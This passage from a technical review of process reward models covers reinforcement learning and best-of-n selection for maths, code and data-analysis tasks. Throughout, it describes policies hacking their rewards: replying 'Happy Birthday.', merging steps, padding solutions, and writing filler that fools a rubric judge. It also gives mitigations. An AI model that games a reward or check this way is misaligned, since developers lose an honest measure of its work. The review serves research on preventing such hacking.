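| B, minimum | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | | | |
| D, sum of later scores | 4.90 | 3.96 | 3.02 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 0.20 |
| D, minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

B's faulty second step earns positive credit under the sum because a good step follows it. The minimum corrects this but also penalises B's sound first step for the error in the second. The minimum also limits D's credit to 0.2, however many easy steps D contains.

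In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by reweighting the scores and leaves the usual summing code unchanged:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j}e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

Lower scores get more weight, and at the paper's setting of $T=0.1$ D's last step gets 99.7 percent of it.

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used about 8,000 MATH problems for reinforcement learning. They compared each solution with the average of seven others for the same problem, a baseline close to GRPO's. The next table gives average accuracies on five maths benchmarks. Its last column covers runs that also used a checker with known answers for a tenth of the problems.

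| Starting model | Before training | Answer checker only | Step scores only | Step scores, 10% of answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Summing the same PRM's step scores made training collapse at step 25, with or without answer checking, and average accuracy had fallen to around 30 percent by step 80. Using the minimum score instead let training reach the checker-only run's accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30 percent as many training steps.

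The 53.3 percent result depends heavily on AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems. The mixed run solved 33 of them and the checker-only run solved 24, which accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points between their averages. The gain on Qwen2.5-7B is smaller but more convincing, because it is spread over four of the five benchmarks. All of these scores come from the best saved version in each run, so they overstate how well every method performs.

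### How the minimum fails

Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Cheng and colleagues also used the checker to track accuracy in the runs that trained on step scores alone. In the run they describe, the share of right answers dropped sharply at training step 270 while the PRM's scores rose. The policy had started to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to return nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score for such a step can't reflect that no solution follows. A reply with no mathematics also has no wrong step to lower the minimum. They saw this kind of failure in every run that trained on step scores alone.

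Subtracting the group's average step reward as a baseline at every step caused a different failure. Solutions with more steps had the baseline subtracted more often, so the policy learned to write each solution as one enormous step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to compare. Subtracting a baseline at each token instead avoided this.

Checking final answers doesn't guarantee stable training either. In one run, a tenth of the problems had known answers and the step rewards were doubled. The policy began to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so the checker passed them. Training collapsed within five updates of when they first appeared. A rule that gave such solutions no reward helped little, because the policy began repeating itself in ways the rule missed.

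### Rewarding progress

Clipping and the minimum change how the scores combine. Another option is to change what each score measures. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, replace the chance of success that a rollout-trained PRM predicts with the change in that chance:

$$r_t=V^{\mu}(\text{after step }t)-V^{\mu}(\text{before step }t)$$

Here $V^{\mu}$ is the chance that a policy $\mu$, the prover, reaches the right answer from that point. An unnecessary step that leaves the chance at 97 percent gets no reward, and one that lowers it is penalised.

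If the prover is the policy in training, these rewards are the advantages in the result by Jia and colleagues, so they can speed up learning but don't change which solutions training favours. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a different prover. It should be neither too strong nor too weak, because a prover that always succeeds or always fails gives good and bad steps the same score. A useful choice is best-of-n sampling from the current policy with a perfect selector. With four attempts, a step that raises the policy's own chance of success from 10 to 30 percent raises the prover's from 34 to 76 percent, which makes the step's contribution easier to see.

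"Rewarding Progress" reports that reinforcement learning with its step rewards needed about a fifth to a sixth as many samples as training on outcome rewards, and that the resulting model was more than 6 percent more accurate. Training the reward model requires rollouts from the prover, the separate model used to measure each step's progress. As with other rollout labels, these take a lot of compute and are sometimes wrong.

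Differencing resembles a progress reward but subtracts in the opposite direction. A progress reward is high when a step improves on the position before it, while differencing gives a step less reward when the next step scores higher. Differencing only makes sense as a way of controlling the total reward.

### Step rewards from outcome labels

A reward model can also produce step rewards without any step labels or rollouts. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start from the implicit reward in DPO and train a language model $\pi_\phi$ so that

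$$r_\phi(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

predicts whether solution $y$ is right. The log-probability of a solution is a sum over its tokens, so this reward splits into one term per token, and a step's reward is the sum of its tokens' terms. If a step has 50 tokens and $\pi_\phi$ makes each of them 10 percent more likely than the reference policy does, the step earns 0.48 at $\beta=0.1$.

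It isn't obvious that such a term says anything about the step. The reason lies in what happens when the reference policy finishes a partial solution $y_{\le t}$ in every possible way:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}\mid y_{\le t}\big]=\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)}$$

This holds because $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two probabilities. Averaging it over the reference policy's continuations cancels their probabilities under that policy and leaves those under $\pi_\phi$, which add up to 1. The total reward up to step $t$ therefore equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$ over possible endings, where endings that score well count for more. Each step's reward is the change in that quantity, so it is another measure of progress. The identity is exact for the learned score $r_\phi$, but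 if $r_\phi$ is wrong about finished solutions, the step rewards will reflect that error.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, which keeps training the implicit PRM during reinforcement learning. An answer checker labels the policy's latest solutions, and the PRM learns from those labels, so it doesn't go out of date as the policy changes. This takes much less work than collecting new step labels, but the checker needs a known answer for each problem.

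In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a PRIME-trained model averaged 48.9 percent, between their own checker-only run (48.3) and their run on step scores alone (49.3). All three started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the training recipes differ too much to rank the methods on gaps this small.

### Rubric scores for whole solutions

Tan and colleagues use "PRM" for a model that reads a whole solution and gives it one score, and "ORM" for an answer checker. Their judge, gpt-oss-20b, receives a reference solution and a rubric that assigns 0 to fatally flawed reasoning, 0.5 to reasoning with minor issues and 1 to fully correct reasoning.

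When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO on the judge's scores alone, its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, rose to 44.0 percent over the first 300 steps. Then its solutions grew much longer and accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 percent within 100 steps, while the judge's average score rose to the maximum of 1. By then the model was writing memorised text unrelated to the question.

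The reward here never exceeded 1 per solution, so rewards adding up without limit can't explain the collapse. Tan and colleagues suggest a feedback loop. A long, wrong solution occasionally gets 0.5, and if the other solutions in its group score lower, GRPO gives it a positive advantage. The next batch then contains more such solutions, and the judge wrongly rewards more of them.

Their remedy, PAPO, computes two advantages and adds them:

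$$A_i=\frac{r_i^{\mathrm{out}}-\mu^{\mathrm{out}}}{\sigma^{\mathrm{out}}}+\frac{r_i^{\mathrm{proc}}-\mu_C^{\mathrm{proc}}}{\sigma_C^{\mathrm{proc}}}$$

The first term uses the answer checker's scores across the whole group. The second uses the judge's scores, with the mean and standard deviation taken only over the set $C$ of right solutions. It is zero for wrong solutions. If the judge gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.5, A's total is $1+1=2$ and B's is $1-1=0$, while C and D stay at $-1$. Training no longer encourages B's lucky answer, and a wrong solution can't gain anything from a high judge score.

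| Reward | OlympiadBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer checker | 46.3 |
| Checker score multiplied by judge score | 46.7 |
| Two advantages, judge scores normalised over the whole group | 49.6 |
| PAPO | 51.3 |

The checker-only run peaked at step 750 and declined to 43.0 percent by the end, while PAPO kept improving. Tan and colleagues attribute much of the gain to groups in which every solution is right, since the checker gives no signal there. Those groups can't explain PAPO's 4.6-point lead over multiplying the checker's score by the judge's. When every solution is right, the checker's score is always 1, so multiplying leaves the judge's scores unchanged, and GRPO normalises them exactly as PAPO does. The lead must come from groups that contain both right and wrong solutions, either directly or through their effect on later training.

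Control runs make two simpler explanations of PAPO's gain unlikely. Replacing the judge's scores with random ones gave worse results than the checker alone, so not every extra signal helps the policy. A run that rewarded length among solutions with correct answers reached 47.0 percent and then fell to 40.5. A larger judge with a finer rubric raised PAPO's result to 54.7 percent, which suggests that the quality of the judgement matters. Three human annotators agreed with the original judge on 94.6 percent of 332 solutions with correct answers, but these solutions came from MATH-500, which is easier than OlympiadBench.

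Normalising the judge's scores within a small set can exaggerate minor flaws. Suppose six solutions in a group of eight are right, and the judge scores five of them at 1 and the other at 0.5. The one scored 0.5 gets a total advantage of $-1.66$, only slightly better than the $-1.73$ for a wrong solution. If eight of 16 solutions are right and one of those is marked down, it gets $-1.65$, which is below the $-1$ for a wrong solution. Tan and colleagues used groups of four and eight, where a right solution always scores above a wrong one. A developer who uses larger groups might need to reduce the weight of the judge's term.

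### Unsupported jumps to the answer

Rubrics can also target a fault that an answer checker rewards. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2026) describes solutions that jump to the right answer without a derivation that supports it, and links these "miracle steps" to memorised answers. Its reward model scores the whole reasoning from 0 to 1 against a rubric written for each problem.

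Training on this reward reduced miracle steps by 71 percent compared with training on outcomes. The share of AIME 2024 problems that the policy solved with sound reasoning in at least one of 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7 to 62.6 percent.

Their result shows that a rubric reward doesn't necessarily lead to the collapse that Tan and colleagues saw. Impressive filler is probably less likely to score well on a rubric written for one problem than on a general three-level scale. But Tan and colleagues cite Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who found that stronger rubric checks reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

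### Shifting step scores by the outcome

PAPO gives every token of a solution the same advantage, so it can't tell the policy which step was wrong. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, keep a separate advantage for each segment of a solution and shift all of them by the outcome:

$$A_t=\frac{r_t-0.5}{0.289}+\Big(R-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)\Big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the PRM's score for the segment that contains token $t$, and $R$ is the outcome reward, which is $+1$ or $-1$ before a penalty for long answers. The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a score uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

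In the four-solution group, D's five good steps each get an advantage of $+0.63$ and its doubtful last step gets $-0.65$, which is close to ideal for a wrong solution with a sound beginning. B's faulty step gets $+0.65$ because the solution's correct answer outweighs the step's low score. Adding an easy step doesn't raise the credit of earlier steps, because each segment's advantage depends only on its own score and the outcome.

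Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 64.4 percent of 500 MATH test problems after training with PRPO and 61.2 percent after GRPO with the checker. It solved 64.2 percent after PURE and 64.0 percent after a method that adds the mean step score to the outcome reward. The three methods that use step scores differ by at most two problems, so the experiment supports using step scores but not any particular way of combining them. On the 7-billion-parameter version, PRPO scored 72.0 percent, PURE 71.4 and GRPO 69.8.

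PRPO's accuracy depends heavily on where solutions are cut into segments. Ding and colleagues cut them at points where the policy is uncertain about the next token, which often mark a new line of thought. Accuracy fell to 2.4 percent when they cut at random points instead, and was 29.8 percent with equal-length segments. A segment that contains both a sound argument and a mistake gets a single score, so training on it either rewards the mistake or penalises the sound argument.

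They also tried replacing the fixed constants with the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the current batch of samples. Accuracy reached 64.0 percent, then dropped to nearly zero from the sixth pass through the data. Under this standard, some steps always fall below average, even when all of them are good. Ding and colleagues argue that penalties on early steps then make the policy less likely to reach later ones, so its answers shrink, though they concede that their mathematical argument for this is incomplete. A 7-billion-parameter policy that they trained on step scores alone did end up producing short, meaningless strings.

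Ding and colleagues also found that running a 7-billion-parameter PRM on its own eight GPUs raised the time per training step from 47 to 81 seconds. PURE used 30 percent as many training steps as the checker-only run. If PURE's steps slowed by the same factor, it would take about half as long as that run but need more hardware.

### Step rewards for agents that analyse data

An agent that analyses data writes code, runs it and reads the result before deciding what to do next. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, found that when scoring such work, existing PRMs miss code that runs without an error message but computes the wrong thing. They also give very low scores to harmless failures, such as guessing a column name and getting an error message that lists the real ones.

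Their own model, DataPRM, runs code to check each step before scoring it. A sound step gets 1, an irrecoverable mistake gets 0, and a mistake that the agent can correct from the feedback gets 0.5. In GRPO, the reward for a whole attempt with $T$ steps is half outcome and half average step score:

$$r=0.5\,r_{\mathrm{outcome}}+0.5\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t$$

If the last step's score disagrees with the outcome, the outcome replaces it. Every correct attempt therefore receives a reward above 0.5 and every incorrect one a reward below it, so an incorrect attempt can't outrank a correct one, however many of its steps score well.

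Trained this way, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scored 78.7 percent on DABench and 64.8 percent on TableBench, two data-analysis benchmarks, outperforming the same model trained on outcomes alone. Qiu and colleagues also tracked entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choices of next token are. In the outcome-only run, entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps and the reward stopped rising. With step scores, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept rising. The benchmark results are better evidence than the rising reward, because that reward includes a learned score.

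### Long, plausible and wrong reasoning

Even when the reward includes an answer checker, a wrong solution can outscore a right one if the step scores can add up to more than a right answer is worth. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases in about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 questions on many subjects. Each good step scores 1, each poor step scores −1, and a right answer adds 1. A wrong solution with twelve good steps and two poor ones therefore gets 10, while a right one with six good steps gets 7.

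With the plain sum, 3.2 percent of all solutions were wrong but had the highest total for their question. That is about 2,700 solutions, a large number for 5,750 questions, though some of those questions may have had no correct solution.

One of their corrections subtracts the solution's average step reward $\bar F$ from every step:

$$F_t'=F_t-\bar F$$

The corrected step rewards always add up to zero, so a solution's total reward depends only on its final answer. Another correction leaves most step rewards unchanged, but lowers them in wrong solutions whose total would otherwise match that of the best correct solution, and raises them in correct solutions that score below the best. With either correction, all the correct solutions in the data and none of the wrong ones get the highest total reward.

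With differencing, 13.5 percent of the solutions were wrong but ranked at the top, which Forbes and colleagues count as a failure. However, only 0.6 percent were right solutions that ranked below the top, so most of the 13.5 percent probably belong to questions with no right solution in the data. The ranking also depends on how heavily a right answer is weighted against the step scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues made a right answer worth five times the highest possible step score, and with that weighting differencing can't rank a wrong solution above a right one.

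Forbes and colleagues compared stored totals and didn't train a policy, so their study shows what the reward would favour but not how fast a policy would exploit it. Their guarantee also has the drawback that all correct solutions score the same, which removes the difference that PAPO is meant to reward. In plain GRPO, which gives each solution a single reward, subtracting the average reward would erase the step scores.

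### What the stable designs share

The methods use different benchmarks, models and reward models, so their accuracies can't be ranked against each other. It is easier to compare whether training stayed stable.

| Reward | Extra easy steps keep adding reward | Checked answers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of step scores (Gao, Xu and colleagues) | yes | all | collapsed |
| Sum of step scores (Cheng and colleagues) | yes | none or 10% | collapsed |
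| Minimum (Cheng and colleagues) | no | none | collapsed later |
| Whole-solution judge (Tan and colleagues) | no | none | collapsed |
| Minimum (Cheng and colleagues) | no | 10% | stable |
| Clipped and differenced scores (Gao, Xu and colleagues) | no | all | stable |
| PAPO | no | all | stable |
| PRPO | no | all | stable |
| DataPRM | no | all | stable |

Every stable design in the table limits the reward for extra steps and uses checked answers. Neither measure is enough alone. Gao, Xu and colleagues had a checked answer for every problem, but the policy still lost most of its accuracy through padding. The policy also learned to fool the whole-solution judge, which didn't reward padding itself. The rubric reward against miracle steps may be an exception, since it scores reasoning without a separate reward for the answer, although a problem-specific rubric can contain much of the same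 information.

Training can collapse even with both features. PRPO collapsed when its standard for a good step changed with the policy, and PURE collapsed when the step rewards counted double. Both failures came late, after hundreds of updates in PURE's case, so they wouldn't have shown up in a short trial run.

These methods also need checked answers, which limits where they apply. PURE needed them for only 800 of its 8,000 problems, which is encouraging for subjects where answers are hard to verify. But those 800 came from the same collection of maths problems as the rest, so the experiment doesn't show whether checking maths answers would prevent reward hacking when a policy writes essays or gives legal advice.

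## Selecting among a fixed set of sampled answers

Reinforcement learning changes the policy and therefore its answers, so a bad result can come from the reward model, the algorithm or a new kind of answer the policy has learned to write. Selecting from stored answers removes most of this uncertainty. A researcher samples $K$ answers to each prompt once, grades them all, and has every reward model score the same pool. Only the reward model and $n$, the number of answers it selects from, then vary. If accuracy falls as $n$ grows, the reward model must be ranking wrong answers near the top.

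One pool gives the result for every $n$ up to $K$. If the researcher draws $n$ of the $K$ answers at random, the answer with rank $j$, counting up from the lowest score, wins with probability

$$\binom{j-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{K}{n}$$

because the other $n-1$ answers must come from the $j-1$ below it. With 32 stored answers, the top-ranked one wins 25 percent of the time at $n=8$ and always at $n=32$. The result at the largest $n$ therefore depends on a single answer per prompt. With 500 prompts and an accuracy near 50 percent, its sampling error is about 2.2 points.

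### Outcome and step labels as selectors

Cobbe and colleagues (2021) reported an early failure of this method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K. They trained an outcome reward model (ORM) on final-answer labels and used it to pick one of many sampled solutions. Accuracy rose at first but fell once they drew more than a few hundred samples per problem. They attributed the fall to rare wrong solutions that the ORM scores highly, which are more likely to appear in a larger set of samples.

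Lightman and colleagues saw a weaker form of the same effect two years later. On the easiest fifth of their MATH problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as $n$ grew, while the PRM's did not. Across all the problems, the ORM was only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM beat both at every $n$ up to 1,860, and its lead widened as $n$ grew.

They also tested best-of-100 on exams published after they had collected the models' pretraining data:

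| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, and its small overall lead comes entirely from the AMC competitions. The individual exams are short, so one problem can move a score by about two points.

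These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the training solutions also differed. The ORM was trained on 100 random solutions per problem, about ten times as much data as the PRM, whose solutions were mostly the "convincing" wrong ones. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human annotators. They trained three kinds of reward model on identical solutions with different labels. The first kind used the large PRM's step labels, up to the first error. The second used one label per solution, which was positive only if the same PRM passed every step. The third used labels from an answer checker.

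In best-of-500 selection, the selector trained on step labels performed best at every training set size. The one trained on outcome labels from the process reward model (PRM) came second, and the one trained on labels from the answer checker came last.

The size of the advantage depends on which outcome baseline is used. Lightman and colleagues prefer the PRM's outcome labels because they think MATH has unusually many solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which makes answer checking look worse than it would elsewhere. They invite readers to disagree, and there is good reason to, because the PRM's outcome labels are built from step judgements and a developer who has only final answers can't produce them. Those labels are the right baseline for measuring how much it helps to know where the error is, but answer checking is closer to the real alternative for a developer deciding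 whether to pay for step labels.

Lightman and colleagues also used the small models to test their practice of labelling convincing wrong solutions. They estimate that it was 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions. This gain makes sense for best-of-n, which selects the highest-scoring answer, because the labels correct the reward model's errors near the top of the ranking.

### Sixty-five combinations of task and reward model

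Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in PPE, a public collection of graded answers. It covers five tasks: mathematics (MATH), science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), following instructions that a program can check (IFEval) and short Python programs (MBPP+). Each task has about 512 prompts, with 32 answers per prompt. The answers come from four policies, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Thirteen learned reward models with 1.8 to 340 billion parameters scored them, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

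As a warning sign, they took the average correctness of the four highest-scoring answers and subtracted the average of all 32. A negative value means that the top eighth of the ranking is worse than a random choice. It was negative in six combinations, all of them on MBPP+:

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Top four minus average | Best $n$ | Loss from best $n$ to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
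| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-7B showed a rise followed by a fall too large to be chance (95 percent interval 1.8 to 10.0 points). For the four models whose best $n$ is 1, selecting among two or more answers gave worse results than taking a single answer.

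An ordinary ranking test on code would have revealed these failures. Two of the six models ranked programs barely better than chance, which is 50 percent, and the other four did worse. PPE contains no clear example of the case described in the theory, where a reward model ranks well overall and fails only in the top few percent.

The same reward model could select well from one policy's programs and badly from another's. Eurus-7B's top four programs were 13.0 points better than average when it chose from Llama-3-8B's, but 12.7 points worse when it chose from Claude 3 Haiku's. The other five reward models' selections were also better than average for some policies and worse for others, so a good result on one policy's answers doesn't show that a reward model will select well from another's.

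The wrong programs near the top of the ranking tended to look polished. They were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs and more often had valid syntax, a description of the function and explanatory text around the code, but they were 13 percentage points less likely to include examples or checks. These are correlations, so they don't establish what raised the scores.

The policies and reward models in PPE all date from 2024 or earlier, and 32 answers are too few to reveal a flaw that affects one answer in a thousand. In a separate study of mathematics, Gui and colleagues sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems. When the question and answer were presented normally, none of four newer reward models showed a statistically supported fall on either benchmark.

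Changing the reward model's input did make accuracy fall. When the Tulu-3 reward model received only the answer, presented as if the user had written it, accuracy on MATH peaked at $n=4$ and fell by 6.0 points by $n=256$. When a placeholder replaced the question but the chat format stayed normal, the fall was 0.8 points, which is within the noise. Much of the larger fall may therefore have come from the wrong chat format, which a developer could easily use by mistake without noticing.

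### Why other experiments find more downturns

In the first experiment of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and treated an existing reward model's scores as the true quality. Their proxy used the same scores, except that they reversed the order among the best 5 to 20 percent of summaries. As n increased, true quality under best-of-n rose and then fell, which the design ensured.

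The experiment shows the effects of a flaw at the top of the ranking, but gives no evidence of how often real reward models have one. The harm from this flaw is also limited, because the highest proxy score goes to the worst summary within the reversed group. Even with unlimited samples, best-of-n would return a summary better than 80 to 95 percent of the others.

In their second experiment, they trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs labelled by a gold reward model, then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Some curves rose and then fell, more visibly when the proxy had less data or when a quarter of its labels had been flipped. Other curves fell from the start, and a few dipped or stayed flat before rising. These results did not reverse any earlier findings.

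This experiment differs from the PPE study in several ways. The smallest PPE reward model is about 40 times larger than these proxies, the PPE curves stop at 32 answers, and PPE uses checked correctness instead of a gold model's score. Proxy size probably explains a good part of the difference in results, since Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies lose quality more slowly as selection gets stronger.

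A disagreement over GSM8K is harder to explain. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and found that accuracy rose and then fell with all three reward models they tried. One of these was the 1-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, which Gui and colleagues also tested on GSM8K. In their data, accuracy with this model fell only 0.7 points between $n=12$ and $n=256$, which could be chance. The benchmark and reward model are the same, so the most obvious difference is the policy, as it was for Eurus-7B on code. The range of $n$ also differs, and the two groups may have graded answers differently.

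### PRMs on unfamiliar reasoning

Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on conventional solutions that move from one step to the next. Reasoning models, which are trained to work at length before answering, write differently, commenting on their own progress, checking results and abandoning attempts.

In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used process reward models (PRMs) to guide seven language models at inference time. The PRMs improved the results of maths models tuned to follow instructions, but did not improve those of reasoning models and sometimes made them worse.

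Dontsov and colleagues looked for a cause by training sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, on the Qwen PRM that Zhang and colleagues released. Of the reasoning features they analysed, 80 percent responded to formatting such as spacing, punctuation and special characters. They conclude that the PRM scores reasoning models' outputs unreliably because those outputs contain patterns absent from standard solutions. This analysis alone doesn't show how much formatting changes the ranking, since a feature can be active without affecting the score much.

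The aggregation rule may add to the problem. A reasoning model can try a wrong step, abandon it and still reach the correct answer. Taking the minimum or the product of the step scores would then give the whole solution a low score because of that step.

PRMs can also score erroneous steps too highly in ordinary solutions. *Reward under Attack* (Bamba, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) tests this by editing solutions, sometimes preserving their meaning and sometimes changing it. According to Gui and colleagues, the paper found that fluent but corrupted steps can keep a high score. A policy can produce such steps without an attacker, and they are more likely to appear as $n$ grows.

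### Choosing how strongly to select

The simplest remedy is to cap $n$. To test this, Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each combination into halves, chose $n$ using one half and measured accuracy on the other, then swapped the halves and repeated the test. If the top four answers in the half used to choose $n$ were worse than average, they picked the best $n$ for that half from eight values between 1 and 32. Otherwise they kept $n=32$.

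Compared with always using $n=32$, the cap gained an average of 0.85 points across all 65 combinations (95 percent interval 0.2 to 1.7). Nearly all of that came from the six combinations with a bad top eighth, where the average gain was 9.2 points. Four of those six gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. For three of those four models, the best $n$ on the full data was 1, which means not using the reward model at all.

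Gui and colleagues also tested how well the top-four measure predicts where a cap will help. It scored 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Plain ranking accuracy scored 0.972, a difference within the margin of error.

Softened selection, or soft best-of-n, keeps all $n$ samples but gives lower-scoring answers some chance. It returns answer $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

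At $\lambda=0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches best-of-n. The weights are those of the best policy under a KL penalty, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$. Gui and colleagues ran a version that uses score ranks, with $\lambda$ tuned on one half of the prompts. This version gained 0.7 points across all combinations and 9.2 on the six bad ones, about as much as the cap did.

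Khalaf and colleagues found that with a well-chosen $\lambda$, performance matched the best result of ordinary best-of-n and then stayed almost level as $n$ grew. In their experiment with reversed scores, it was about 10 percent better than best-of-n from roughly 50 samples onward, even when only the top 5 percent of scores were reversed.

Their algorithm for setting the strength is HedgeTune. It needs a calibration set with both proxy scores and true quality, and it looks for the point where selecting slightly harder neither helps nor hurts. For best-of-n, with $Q(u)$ again the average true quality at score quantile $u$, it solves

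$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

The left side is the rate at which expected quality changes with $n$. In the worked example, $Q(u)$ is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$ with a maximum of 1, so quality rises slowly with the score and then drops to zero at the very highest scores. The solution is $n=\sqrt{12\times13}\approx12.5$. Expected quality is 0.19 at $n=1$, 0.68 at $n=12$ or 13, and 0.32 at $n=80$.

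Expected quality can have more than one turning point as $n$ grows, so the theorem Khalaf and colleagues use to justify the search is wrong as stated. They claim there is at most one, whatever the true reward. Suppose $Q$ is 0.2 for the lower half of the scores, 0.7 up to the 90th percentile, 0.1 up to the 99th, and 0.7 above that. Expected quality is then 0.40 at $n=1$, 0.49 at $n=3$, 0.28 at $n=25$ and 0.65 at $n=256$. The equation has one solution near 3 and another near 25, and the second is the worst choice in that range. Some of their own trained proxies also produced curves that dipped before rising. A developer with a calibration set can avoid the problem by computing expected quality at every $n$ the set allows and choosing the $n$ that gives the highest value.

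They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which replaces the fixed $n$ with one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this method reaches a given average score with at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the best policy under a KL penalty. A developer could use it to preview how different penalty strengths would change the answers without training a policy for each.

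### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Capping $n$ doesn't change how the answers are ranked, so it can at most match the result at the best $n$. Yu and colleagues change the ranking by subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that appears to be out of distribution for the reward model.

They measure unfamiliarity with a small second network, the predictor. It learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features, $T(x,y)$, on ordinary answers sampled from the policy. Its errors should be small on answers like those and larger on unusual ones. The adjusted score is

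$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\big\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\big\|^2$$

where $P(x,y)$ is the predictor's output. Training the predictor takes prompts and samples but no labels.

They trained it only on GSM8K, then tested selection on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The reward model was OASST, an older open model.

| Benchmark | Selection by | Accuracy at the best $n$ | Accuracy at $n=512$ |
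|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| GSM8K | both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MATH-500 | both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BigBench-Hard | penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined score beat the reward model's best result by 3.3 points, whereas capping $n$, the number of sampled answers, could at most have matched that result. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy with the penalty rises steadily as $n$ increases, but in their table it ends 1.5 points below its peak.

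The penalty alone beat the reward model on all three benchmarks, and on the two harder ones, adding the reward model to the penalty made the results worse. The experiment therefore shows that the method can improve selection when the reward model is poor, but not how much the penalty would help with a good one.

Part of the gain may also come from answer format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution that ignored the required format near the top of 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it close to the bottom. A filter that rejected badly formatted answers would have had the same effect. The choice of features also matters: accuracy on GSM8K at $n=512$ was 81.0 percent when the predictor learned to imitate the reward model, but at most 74.9 percent when it learned to imitate a random network.

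Yu and colleagues note that the pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues rarely beats best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) is designed to apply pessimism only where necessary. According to Gui and colleagues, the method estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and uses the estimate to set a point between best-of-n and a pessimistic rule.

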